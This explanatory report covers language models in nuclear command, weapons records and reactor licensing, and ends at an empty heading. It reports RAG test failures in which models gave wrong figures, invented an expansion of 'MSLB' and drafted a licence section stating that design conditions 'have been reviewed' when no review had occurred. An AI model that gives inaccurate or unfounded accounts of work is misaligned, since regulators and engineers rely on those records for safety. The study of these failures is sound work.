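# Language models in nuclear command and nuclear safety records: assurance, verification and accountability

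## Nuclear command, nuclear records and language models

Nuclear weapons and facilities depend on written records of which warhead sits on which missile, when a part inside the warhead expires, who may work on it and how much plutonium a room may hold. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text by predicting what comes next. Weapons laboratories, military staffs and reactor operators have begun to use such models, or to consider using them, to search and summarise these records and to draft new ones. The models are fast and often right, but their errors are usually written as competently as their correct statements, so a reader who has only the text has little way to tell them apart.

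Most public detail about how nuclear states keep their records comes from the United States, so most of the examples are American.

### Warning, decision, order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support a leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the US system, from infrared satellites to land lines and the receivers aboard bombers. Separate military programmes added these from the 1950s onward.

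Warning has to be quick, because an intercontinental missile can arrive in less than thirty minutes. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides warning into four steps. Sensors on the ground and in orbit detect an event. Analysts combine the sensor data with intelligence. Operators hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. Finally, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, that commander is the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command. The people making the assessment look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, because a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other.

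Decision support is what happens around the President, who alone can authorise nuclear use. Advisers brief the President on whether a strike would achieve its aims and on its diplomatic, military and legal consequences. The options come from plans that staff prepared long before, and those plans rest on stored numbers. Planners estimate the chance that a weapon will do the intended damage with a simple product:

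damage expectancy = weapon system reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability to penetrate × probability of damage

Weapon system reliability comes from test data on the warhead and its delivery system. Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike, and probability to penetrate is the chance that it gets past air defences. Probability of damage is the chance that a weapon that arrives and detonates causes at least the specified damage. This depends partly on the type of target, and the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of how vulnerable particular targets are. Because planners multiply these figures, one that is ten per cent too high makes the result ten per cent too high, and the result doesn't show which figure caused the error.

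The last of the three jobs is transmitting orders. Command centres at the Pentagon and in Nebraska connect the President to missile silos, bombers and submarines, and aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

The Pentagon lists five functions, four of which fit the scheme above: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making and force direction. The fifth, force management, covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces, and includes most of the weapons paperwork.

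Nuclear surety is the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The governing rule, as the Department of Defense states it in *Nuclear Surety*, is that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The "always" half is usually called positive control and the "never" half negative control (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). The two conflict because, for example, an extra lock that makes unauthorised use harder also gives an authorised launch one more way to fail. Records matter to both. A maintenance record that wrongly shows an expired part as good threatens positive control. A custody record that lists a live warhead as a training unit threatens negative control, because crews handle the two differently.

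### The records and what rests on them

Custody and maintenance records track each weapon by serial number. The central US database holds serial data on every nuclear weapon and major component, along with its locations, past status and maintenance history, according to the National Archives and Records Administration's *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, a 2018 filing. The Department of Defense says its maintenance reports are meant to provide accountability for work on the stockpile in peace, crisis and war.

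A missile's reentry system is its front section, which holds the warhead. Before a crew at a silo may lower one onto the missile, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Accountability Procedures* (2025) requires both the person who transported it and the chief of the team that will install it to compare its serial number, by eye, with the number on the custody form. Some components have limited lives, and at least once a quarter headquarters staff send units a schedule giving the location, weapon type, serial number and expiry date for each replacement. If a date in that schedule is wrong, a unit changes the part too early or leaves it in too long.

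Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a certifying official decides who may do such work, based on a security investigation, personnel and health records, job qualifications and a face-to-face interview. If a technician is deployed for more than 60 days outside the programme's continuing evaluation, staff screen the technician's personnel and health records for the whole absence, and the official holds an interview, before nuclear duty resumes. If a summary of the health record omitted one sedating prescription, the official could reach a different decision.

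The Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) builds and dismantles the weapons, runs a parallel scheme that recertifies people every year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), officials must resolve any doubt about a person's eligibility in favour of safety or national security. The rule is sensible, but it protects only when there is evidence in the person's file that raises a doubt.

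Design archives record how people made and tested nuclear weapons. They matter more now because the United States maintains its weapons without nuclear test explosions, so engineers rely on old data. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps a classified library, the National Security Research Center, with tens of millions of items. Its staff also use records from Rocky Flats, a closed plant that Los Alamos says built thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The NNSA recently planned a $2.5 million set of experiments, but former Rocky Flats employees remembered that the plant had already done them. Los Alamos reports that staff found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes, and the money went to something else.

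A safety basis is the approved set of analyses and limits that shows a nuclear facility can be operated safely. At US Energy Department facilities, its main document is the documented safety analysis, which covers the hazards, the accidents they could cause and the controls that prevent or contain those accidents. A supervisor deciding whether one more container of plutonium may enter a room relies on a limit from this analysis. The supervisor normally sees the limit without the reasoning behind it, which assumes a particular accident, such as a fire of a certain size, and particular equipment that still works during it.

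Reactor licence documents serve a similar purpose for commercial power plants. The operator's safety analysis report describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents, and the technical specifications set the conditions under which it may run. If one of a plant's emergency diesel generators fails, the shift crew checks the technical specifications to find how long the reactor may keep running without it. The limit is commonly 72 hours, after which the crew must begin shutting the reactor down. An assistant that returned the figure for a different plant, or from a superseded revision, could give the crew a wrong number that looks plausible.

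### How a language model produces a sentence

Developers build a language model by giving it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before. They then train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

In use, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to what is already there and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

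P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the pieces of text in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on the text so far, and none has a term for a warhead or a storage bunker.

In a hypothetical case, a technician asks a language model when a component in weapon 4471 expires. After producing "The component expires in", the model gives March a probability of 40 per cent and June 25 per cent, with the rest spread over other months. The software picks March. The technician would see the same sentence if the model had given March 99 per cent. The probabilities are somewhat informative, since much of the training text was true and likely wording often matches the facts, but the finished sentence omits them. A hedge such as "it appears that" does not reliably show the uncertainty, because the hedge is predicted text too.

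Fluent wording is therefore not evidence that a language model's statement is true. It is weak evidence when the author is human, because somebody who writes an assured, detailed paragraph about a valve usually has some experience with it. Readers learned to trust such writing from a lifetime of reading human prose, but that reason for trust does not apply to a language model.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way of trying to tie the model's text to real documents. Software fetches passages from a document store, and the model answers from them. In a common design, the software cuts the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the user's question, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input beside the question. The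 model then generates an answer as it would for any other input.

RAG lets the model draw on documents that were never in its training data, which covers most of what a weapons laboratory or a missile base holds. The system can also show the reader which passages it retrieved. However, the model still generates its answer by prediction, and the closest passage may not be the right one. For example, the system could retrieve last year's expiry schedule instead of this year's because the two read almost identically.

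### Confident errors and absent authors

A confident error is a wrong statement presented to its reader without any sign of doubt. A clerk's neat typing mistake counts, but a wrong date marked "unverified" does not. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a confident error with no basis in any source. If the model gives the technician June because the software fetched last year's schedule, that is a confident error that somebody can trace to an old document. If the model gives March when no document contains any date, that is fabrication, and it can't be traced to a source.

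Provenance is the traceable link from a statement to the document and place it came from. Nuclear record-keepers practised it long before computers. When an Air Force custody form contains a mistake, the Department of the Air Force has staff draw a line through the entry, initial it and write the correct information clearly. A later reader can see the old entry, the new one and who initialed the change. A summary of the same form would probably keep only the corrected entry.

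Provenance lets a reader check one statement, while assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a whole system will do what is required of it. A team that has had six good months with a search tool has confidence in it, but for assurance the team would need evidence that covers the work the tool will actually do and that a sceptical outsider could examine.

Both matter so much in nuclear work because people often rely on a record decades after it was made, when its author has retired or died and nobody can ask what a figure meant. Poor records have already contributed to one expensive delay in the United States. To refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, the NNSA needed a classified material codenamed Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Fox News, in *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, quoted the Government Accountability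 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. This was part of the reason the work was delayed by more than a year. In a reply that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces, the NNSA called such trouble normal when restarting complex production and said it had since solved every problem.

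In the Fogbank case, records were missing, and engineers knew they lacked the information. A confident error is harder to notice because it reads like knowledge, so nobody looks for the correct information. The Rocky Flats case ended better, but it too depended on people who remembered the original experiments and could tell their colleagues that the documents existed. Such people can also recognise a figure that looks wrong, but they will not be around for the whole life of the archive.

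Institutions have long used signatures, initials and named custodians to make up for the author's absence when a record is read. Each ties a statement to a person who was in a position to know it, such as the team chief who read the serial number on the warhead. A language model that drafts an entry did not observe the warhead, and the person who signs the draft may not have either. If someone later questions the model about the entry, the reply will be a new prediction rather than a memory of how the first answer was produced. An engineer who opens the file in 2050 will have only the entry and whatever provenance someone kept with it.

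## Where language models are being used or proposed

The language models known to be in use in the US nuclear system mostly search archives, answer office questions and help regulators read licence applications. Uses closer to the weapons appear in officials' plans and requests to industry, which usually refer to "AI" in general. That could mean a language model, or software that sorts radar tracks or predicts when a pump will wear out. All of these can make mistakes, but good prose can make a language model's mistakes more believable.

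### Warning and command

Errors in missile warning can affect a nuclear decision most directly. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, which could help operators rule out false alarms. This is a classification task, and nothing in Agahi's description suggests that the software uses a language model.

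The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for the armed forces. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), it asked companies for software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data would have to reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. Bids were due by 24 September. DIU does not ask for a language model by name, but a bidder could well use one to read the intelligence reports, which are written text.

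The system would show its output to human operators as graphics and send it directly to other machines. DIU wants each alert to carry a confidence score and the system to supply provenance. It also wants the alerts to work whether an analyst handles them, a person supervises and can step in, or an automated process acts on them. In the last case, nobody would read the confidence score before the process acted.

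*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the request as a missile-defence project, and DIU does not mention nuclear warning. However, missile defence and nuclear warning are hard to separate because US infrared satellites serve both. If one program interprets the radar and infrared data together, a single fault in it could make both appear to show the same attack, so they would no longer be independent sources.

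Officers have been more open about what they want from AI in the rest of NC3. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covers a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers at a symposium that year. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director of the command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from national leaders to the forces, based on the state of many communication links, some of them compromised.

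Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before it happens, to make sure the transmitted data are exactly right. But Neuman's reason for using AI was that a human operator cannot work out which route is safest. The operator could check the wording of the message but would have to trust the AI's choice of route.

Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested less time-sensitive work for AI. It could analyze historical data to predict when NC3 equipment needs maintenance, help plan upgrades and identify trends in cybersecurity. If a maintenance prediction were wrong, there would usually be time for an inspection.

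General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear operations, came closest to describing work for a language model. In remarks from November 2024 quoted by TWZ, he talked about getting through intelligence products faster and knowing the status of the forces. He also wanted to be able to offer the President options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Staff spend part of those hours checking, and a wrong stored figure isn't visible in the finished option.

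These are all aspirations, and the evidence of progress is mixed. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Cotton's successor as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. Three months later, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on NC3 cybersecurity was going ahead. These accounts can both be true if Strategic Command uses AI mostly for staff analysis and not in the communication links that carry warnings and orders. AI could still affect decisions in that case, because commanders read what their staff write.

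The officers on the panel stressed that a human will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, considers that promise necessary but not enough.

### Maintaining and certifying the weapons

The Minuteman III is the only land-based intercontinental missile in the US arsenal, and the Air Force keeps 400 of them ready to launch. Davis (2026), who commands the bombers and land-based missiles, told the Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that the missile has been on alert for 55 years and that 98 per cent of the force is fit for its mission. Davis also counted 410 "age-out risks" that could reduce the number of available missiles, and described suppliers that no longer make the parts.

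The data that staff need to manage those parts are scattered across about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked industry for an AI agent to bring the data together, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment*. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works through a task in steps and chooses which sources or tools to use at each one. This agent would take in design drawings, maintenance data and other material, and show them to users through a single interface in close to real time. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified information, and the Air Force might later extend the agent to secret material.

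The Air Force has only sought this tool, and earlier attempts to centralise the data failed. The request gives AI no stated role in launching or operating the missiles, but an error in the maintenance data could still weaken positive control. Suppose two of the 60 systems hold different expiry dates for the same part because somebody updated only one of them after an inspection. A sergeant who compiles the schedule by hand will probably see both dates and call someone. If the agent picks one date and displays only that, the sergeant has no reason to call.

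The only performance target that Breaking Defense reports is to reduce manual compilation by a "measurable amount", which the Air Force would negotiate with the contractor. This is a reasonable goal because the work takes so many hours. But manual compilation is also how people find out that their records disagree, so the contract would need a separate measure of how many disagreements the agent detects and reports.

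Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs warheads, aims to use AI to cut the time for producing weapons safety documents from three to five years to 18 months. The effect on safety would depend on which steps are shortened. Finding old analyses faster would do little harm. Shortening the review removes a check, and faster drafting can also remove a check, because engineers often notice a hazard while trying to write down why it can't happen.

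### Reviewing reactor licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. In August 2025 it launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, as FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes. The NRC's *How We Are Using SI*, a public inventory that the agency last updated in November 2026, lists SimplifAI as deployed and states that such tools do not replace professional judgement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

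The most detailed account of SimplifAI in use concerns power uprates, which are licence changes that let a reactor run at higher power. At higher power, the cooling systems must remove more heat, both in normal operation and after an accident. Nakanishi explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that a review covers about 120 technical areas and draws on 17 branches of the agency, which wants to finish in under 12 months. Staff give SimplifAI the application and a curated set of documents, then use prompts that colleagues wrote in advance.

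One sample prompt is for a one-page summary in plain language. It lists several things to include, then adds "any other necessary licensing basis information" (the licensing basis is the set of requirements the plant must meet). What counts as necessary therefore depends on the model. A project manager can check each line of the summary against the application, but any requirement the model left out won't be there to check.

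In another prompt, the model sorts the technical sections of an application into three bins, using criteria from NRC guidance, and explains each choice. The NRC is moving to graded reviews, in which staff put more effort into some sections than others, so a section in the wrong bin could get less scrutiny than it needs. A reviewer can check the explanation against the guidance, but a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong choice.

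Nakanishi also describes a version for technical reviewers, which compares an application with earlier ones, checks it against questions the NRC asked in past reviews and supplies templates for the evaluation. Staff were testing these prompts on current applications. Nakanishi says that the tool must always assist a human in the loop, and that the NRC will not take shortcuts in curating the documents because the tool works best on curated input.

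The agency plans further uses. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists licence renewals, reviews of advanced reactors and preparation for inspections among the uses under way or in development. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) also includes pilot agents in the plans for 2026, as well as help with the first check of whether an application is complete enough to review. Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March 2026 that most of the agency's uses were still pilots and that the inventory, which has only four entries, groups many uses together.

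Applicants are adopting similar tools. Idaho National Laboratory is working with a Microsoft system that drafts licensing documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft’s AI to streamline nuclear licensing*. The Department of Energy has demonstrated converting a safety analysis into NRC licensing documents. One language model could soon write a section that another summarises for the regulator. An engineer on each side would still be responsible for reading the section, but each might assume that the other had read it more closely.

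### Archives, research and office work

Terrier is a search and chat tool for classified weapons documents at Los Alamos. Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*, reports that researchers can now use it to search more than two million documents, with more to come. Text-recognition software turns scans of typed and handwritten pages into digital text. A language model then summarizes each document, picks out keywords and extracts metadata, the catalogue information used to find documents. These feed a knowledge graph, a map of weapons concepts and the connections between them. When a researcher asks a question, Terrier uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find relevant documents.

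In the first step, older text-recognition software often misread documents, which led to inaccurate metadata and poor indexing. In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software. The remaining errors may be harder to spot than the old ones because a language model now processes the software's output. Garbled raw text can alert a reader to a misreading, but if the software reads 1.8 as 18, the model's summary can give 18 in a clean sentence.

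Bartman writes that weapons experts can review the extracted metadata, but does not say that they do. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, said that it would be better to have humans curate the documents, but the team calculated that this would take one person about 2,000 years. Checking the metadata would be quicker. At five minutes a document, two million documents would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for 20 people. That is possible, but the 20 would need security clearances and enough knowledge of weapons to recognise a mistake, and the laboratory has other work for such people, so checking a sample is more realistic.

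The user has to do the other check. *Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI* (Ham, 2026), a set of slides on Terrier, shows that the chat function links to the documents behind its answers. The slides also list "preventing hallucinations" among the project's challenges. A researcher can open a linked document and see whether it supports the answer, but the links don't reveal relevant documents that Terrier failed to retrieve. If a search had missed the Rocky Flats records, it could easily have returned other credible documents, and the NNSA would have repeated the old experiments.

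Ham says security is Terrier's first mission. The system assigns documents to access groups as it takes them in, so an error at that point could hide a document from someone who needs it or show it to someone who shouldn't see it. Ham also notes that the team can easily swap one language model for another. This is useful because models improve quickly, but a year of good experience with one model is limited evidence of how well its replacement will work.

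Ham expected Terrier to connect soon to Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network. In August 2025, the NNSA announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer (NNSA, 2025). Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, share the machine and use it to study plutonium ageing, among other subjects. An error in that work could distort a judgement about how long a warhead's plutonium core will last. The announcement describes the hardware and the research topics but not how researchers check the models' answers. Colleagues can repeat a calculation or compare it with an experiment, but without nuclear test explosions some of the comparisons have to be indirect.

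Sandia's chat tool is the furthest from any weapon. Sandia National Laboratories reports in *SandiaAI chat* that in May 2024 it gave staff its own separate copy of ChatGPT, where they could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. More than 10,000 people had tried it when Sandia wrote the account, using it to write code, improve emails and fill in performance reviews. Sandia spent six months testing the system before launch, and the tests it describes checked whether the system could handle the load and resist attack. Those are sensible tests for an email assistant, but they don't measure how often its answers are true.

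Office tools tend to end up being used for more serious work. Erica Grong, who oversaw risk management for the project, looked forward to uploading data and having the tool write a test plan "that I can just edit". The editor is then the check on the plan, but can easily miss a test that the model left out, because an editor works from what is on the page.

### Britain, France, China and Russia

Kimball collects the clearest public statements from the other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which concern the role of humans in decisions on nuclear use. In a 2022 paper, Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" these decisions. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia reported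 in May 2026 that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role.

The British and French wording covers more than the Chinese wording, because a summary that a leader reads helps inform the decision even if it doesn't determine the outcome. None of these statements describes a tool or the documents it processes, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a British or Russian technician uses a language model to look up a warhead's maintenance history. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control of command systems that include AI, but a state could comply fully without naming any software.

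Public information about American uses is also incomplete, though there is more of it. The NRC's inventory excludes classified, sensitive and research uses, and the public knows about Terrier because Los Alamos chose to write about it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, observes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that few studies assess AI across the whole nuclear enterprise. An outsider probably could not write one, because so much of the enterprise is hidden from the public.

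### Time to catch an error

The uses closest to a launch decision leave the least time to check a model's output, and the role of language models in them is also the least certain. Uses in archives leave decades for checking, but the extra time helps only if someone has a reason to open the original document. A fluent summary removes some of those reasons.

| Task | Status | Possible harm (inferred) | Time to catch an error (estimated) |
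|---|---|---|---|
| Combining missile-threat data | Sought, 2026 | A false or missed attack in the threat picture | Seconds to minutes |
| Routing orders and preparing options in NC3 | Stated aim | A delayed order, or an option that rests on a wrong figure | Minutes |
| Uniting Minuteman III data | Sought, July 2026 | A part replaced too late, or too early | Days to years |
| Writing weapons safety documents at Livermore | Stated aim | A missing hazard or an inadequate control | Months of drafting and review, then years of use |
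| Reviewing reactor power uprates with SimplifAI | Chatbot deployed; review prompts on trial | Too little scrutiny of a safety question | Up to about a year before the decision |
| Searching weapons archives with Terrier | Running | A missed or misdescribed test result | Days to decades |
| Weapons research on Venado | Running since 2025 | A wrong estimate of how a material ages | Months to years |
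| Office work with SandiaAI Chat | Launched May 2024 | Faulty code or a gap in a test plan | Hours to months |

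## How a language model puts a wrong fact into a record

An engineer drafting a power uprate application needs the design pressure of the reactor's containment, the sealed building that must hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. The figure for the Joseph M. Farley plant in Alabama is 54 psig (pounds per square inch above outside air pressure), but a RAG system gave 55 when researchers at Idaho National Laboratory asked for it.

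The test comes from *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, July 2025), a study of whether such systems could help utilities write these applications. The researchers gave the system 20 files, totaling 6,662 pages, that contained Farley's technical specifications, its safety analysis report, and the explanatory notes to a generic set of specifications. They withheld the application that Farley's owner had submitted and used one sentence from it as an answer key. According to that sentence, the containment spray system keeps the peak pressure below 54 psig during a loss-of-coolant accident or a main steam line break. The model's instructions were to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure and not to invent information.

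The paper sorts the system's failures into five types: retrieving the wrong document, misinterpreting the right one, answering from training instead of the documents, hallucinating, and declining to answer. It describes one success and five failures, but the researchers picked these cases to show how the system can fail, so they aren't evidence of a five-in-six failure rate.

It is also unclear which model gave the answers. The introduction names OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the conclusion names AiVA, an Idaho tool built on GPT-4o. But the pages that describe the tests name Phi-3-small, a much smaller Microsoft model that can run on local computers. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up from that September, describes most of the same cases and names Phi-3, so the small model is the more likely source.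 If so, the answers are weak evidence about larger models, although several of the failures began before the model generated any text.

### Scanning and splitting

Many plant documents exist only as scans, so software first has to turn the page images into text. In the September report, Mapes and colleagues show a heading that came out as "SJRVEILLANCE REQUIREMENTS" and a control rod drive mechanism, or CRDM, that became a "CROM". Any reader can correct the heading, but "CROM" looks like a real acronym, and a search for "CRDM" will miss it. A misread digit is worse, since numbers have no spelling to check.

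Language models can also misread graphs and tables. One Farley graph has a separate curve for each reactor pressure, and the acceptable operating region lies below the curve for the reactor's current pressure. When the researchers showed the graph to a Microsoft model that can process images, it identified the region below a single curve as acceptable, regardless of pressure.

The software then cuts the text into passages. A passage usually comes without the title page, the revision number or any note at the front that explains the document's conventions. An engineer with the whole document open can turn back to these, but the language model receives only the passages the search returns.

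### Retrieval and the figure in brackets

The usual measure of how close a passage is to the question is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

q is the list of numbers that represents the question, and d is the list that represents the passage. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes. A score near 1 means the two texts probably concern the same subject. It doesn't show whether the passage applies to this plant or whether a newer revision has replaced it.

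The model answered that Farley's containment design pressure "is 55 psig", a figure from the notes to the NRC's standard technical specifications. The NRC publishes these specifications as templates for each family of reactor designs, and plants adapt them. The notes gave the pressure as "[55] psig", where the square brackets most likely mark a placeholder that each plant replaces with its own number. Farley's own figure was on page 6.2-6 of its safety analysis report, but the system retrieved the template instead.

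The model left out the brackets, which were the only sign in the passage that the number was a placeholder, and so stated a wrong number as fact. Removing the template from the document store would have prevented this, but the researchers had included the template because it contains facts that the other documents lack.

An error of one psi is easy to overlook, and this one is unsafe because it makes the limit too high. If engineers calculated that an accident would raise the pressure to 54.5 psig, the result would exceed Farley's real limit but pass when checked against the wrong one.

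Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the researchers typed only "peak design pressure containment", the system found the right page and answered 54. In the September version, when they named the Farley plant in the question, the system retrieved an irrelevant document and answered "I don't know". Three wordings of one question produced 55, 54 and no answer, although the setup may have changed between the two reports. When a question used the abbreviation "CSS", the system missed the page on the containment spray system, which spells out the name. Spelling it out in the question improved the search, but the system still did not find the page.

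A larger test suggests that retrieval can make answers worse. Mapes and colleagues used one language model to draw 450 questions from the Farley application and another to score each answer from 0 to 100 for closeness to the original. AiVA averaged 58.7 with no retrieved documents, and 52.7 or 46.3 with them, depending on the search method. A small Llama model improved from 32.9 to 43.9 or 41.3. A plausible explanation is that irrelevant passages made the stronger model less likely to reproduce facts it could give without retrieval, while the weaker model could give fewer such facts to begin with. The scores measure closeness to the original, not the percentage of answers that were right.

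### Generation when the passage is missing

In the July paper, Mapes and colleagues asked the model whether the spray system keeps the pressure below the design limit. The search returned irrelevant text, but the model answered yes and explained how the spray condenses steam. The explanation came from its training data and was correct, but a user who checks a few such answers and finds them right could come to trust a search that isn't finding the relevant documents.

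The researchers then asked whether the spray system increases or decreases the pressure during a loss-of-coolant accident or an "MSLB". The model correctly answered that it decreases the pressure, but expanded MSLB, unprompted, as "Minor Stationary Leak". The abbreviation stands for main steam line break, the rupture of a large pipe that carries steam towards the turbine. The model's expansion appears in none of the documents and makes a serious accident sound trivial.

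When asked to define MSLB, the model answered that it didn't know, because the retrieved passages did not contain the term. The model was right to abstain, but the system had failed to retrieve the term, which was on page 6.2-31 of the safety analysis report. An ordinary word search would have found it.

The instruction not to invent information was the same in both cases. The results probably differed because the direct question asked only for the missing definition, so "I don't know" was a natural reply. In the other question, the abbreviation was incidental, and spelling it out was a common way to continue the sentence. If so, a tester who sees a tool correctly decline to define an abbreviation learns little about whether it will invent definitions in longer answers.

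### Citations that lead nowhere

The model correctly gave the design pressure as 54 psig but cited table 6.2-6 of the safety analysis report, which does not contain it. In July the researchers blamed the model for misinterpreting the report, but in September they blamed the report itself, which mentions the design pressure of 54 psig and adds "as shown in table 6.2-6". An engineer could reasonably take those words to refer to the calculated peak pressure, which comes earlier in the same sentence.

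Provenance is supposed to let a reader check a statement, but here the check would give the wrong result. Someone who found no design pressure in the table might reject a correct figure. A quick look would also seem to confirm the incorrect figure of 55 psig, because the cited passage contains the number 55.

### Drafting a section from other plants' sections

Writing a document gives a model more opportunities for error than answering a question. Mapes and colleagues asked AiVA to write the part of Farley's application that covers the control rod drive mechanisms. They gave it the matching sections from other plants as examples, along with ten pages retrieved from Farley's documents.

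The draft gave the temperature of the coolant entering the reactor as 553.8°F instead of Farley's 541.1°F, and named the 1974 edition of an engineering code instead of the 1968 edition. The examples in the researchers' appendix suggest that the model copied these facts from other plants, though the researchers treat the errors as hallucinations. The 553.8°F matches the application for the Shearon Harris plant, and the 1974 edition matches the one for Millstone. In this case a checker could trace the errors, but only if they thought to look in other plants' files.

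The draft also stated that the existing design conditions "have been reviewed" for the effects of the uprate, but nobody had reviewed them. The other plants' applications contain similar sentences, presumably because their engineers had done the work. A regulator reads such a sentence as evidence that an analysis exists. A document search cannot confirm that it does, so somebody has to ask the engineers.

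### A drafted safety chapter

In February 2026, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues set a longer task for the Microsoft drafting tool that Idaho has been working with. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), they used it to write the opening chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. The analysis covered a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor at DOME, an Idaho test site for reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool was a pre-release version that ran on GPT-4o, with separate agents for research, writing and review.

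The evaluation had three parts. The researchers compared one section, on the facility's major structures, with versions from two newer chatbots, ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Claude (Sonnet 4.6). They then regenerated that section with different retrieval settings. Finally, nuclear safety analysts read the whole chapter.

For the comparison, the researchers scored each version from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

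| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The clearest factual error was in the containment's leakage limit. The design document set it at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a pressure of 10 psig, and both newer models reproduced that figure. The Microsoft tool gave 10,500, which the researchers did not find in any of the source documents. The model may have combined the 10 and the 5,500, but nobody can tell from the output. A test crew that relied on the draft could pass a building that leaked at nearly twice its limit.

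These scores can't be converted into an error rate, because the researchers don't report how many checkable statements the section contains or how many were wrong. A score of 2 could reflect one serious mistake or a dozen. They also scored only one section, and a language model can produce different text each time it runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model either, because the Microsoft tool and the chatbots handle documents differently.

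An answer can also get full marks despite an omission or a possible error. ChatGPT received a 5 for factual correctness but did not mention the reactor's protection system. Claude's description of that system received a 5 for technical semantics. It says that two out of four channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, but then lists only three channels, A, B and C. This may not be an error, because the fourth channel could be housed elsewhere, for example. A reader would need to check the design documents to find out, but would have no reason to do so after seeing a perfect score.

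### What the retrieval settings changed

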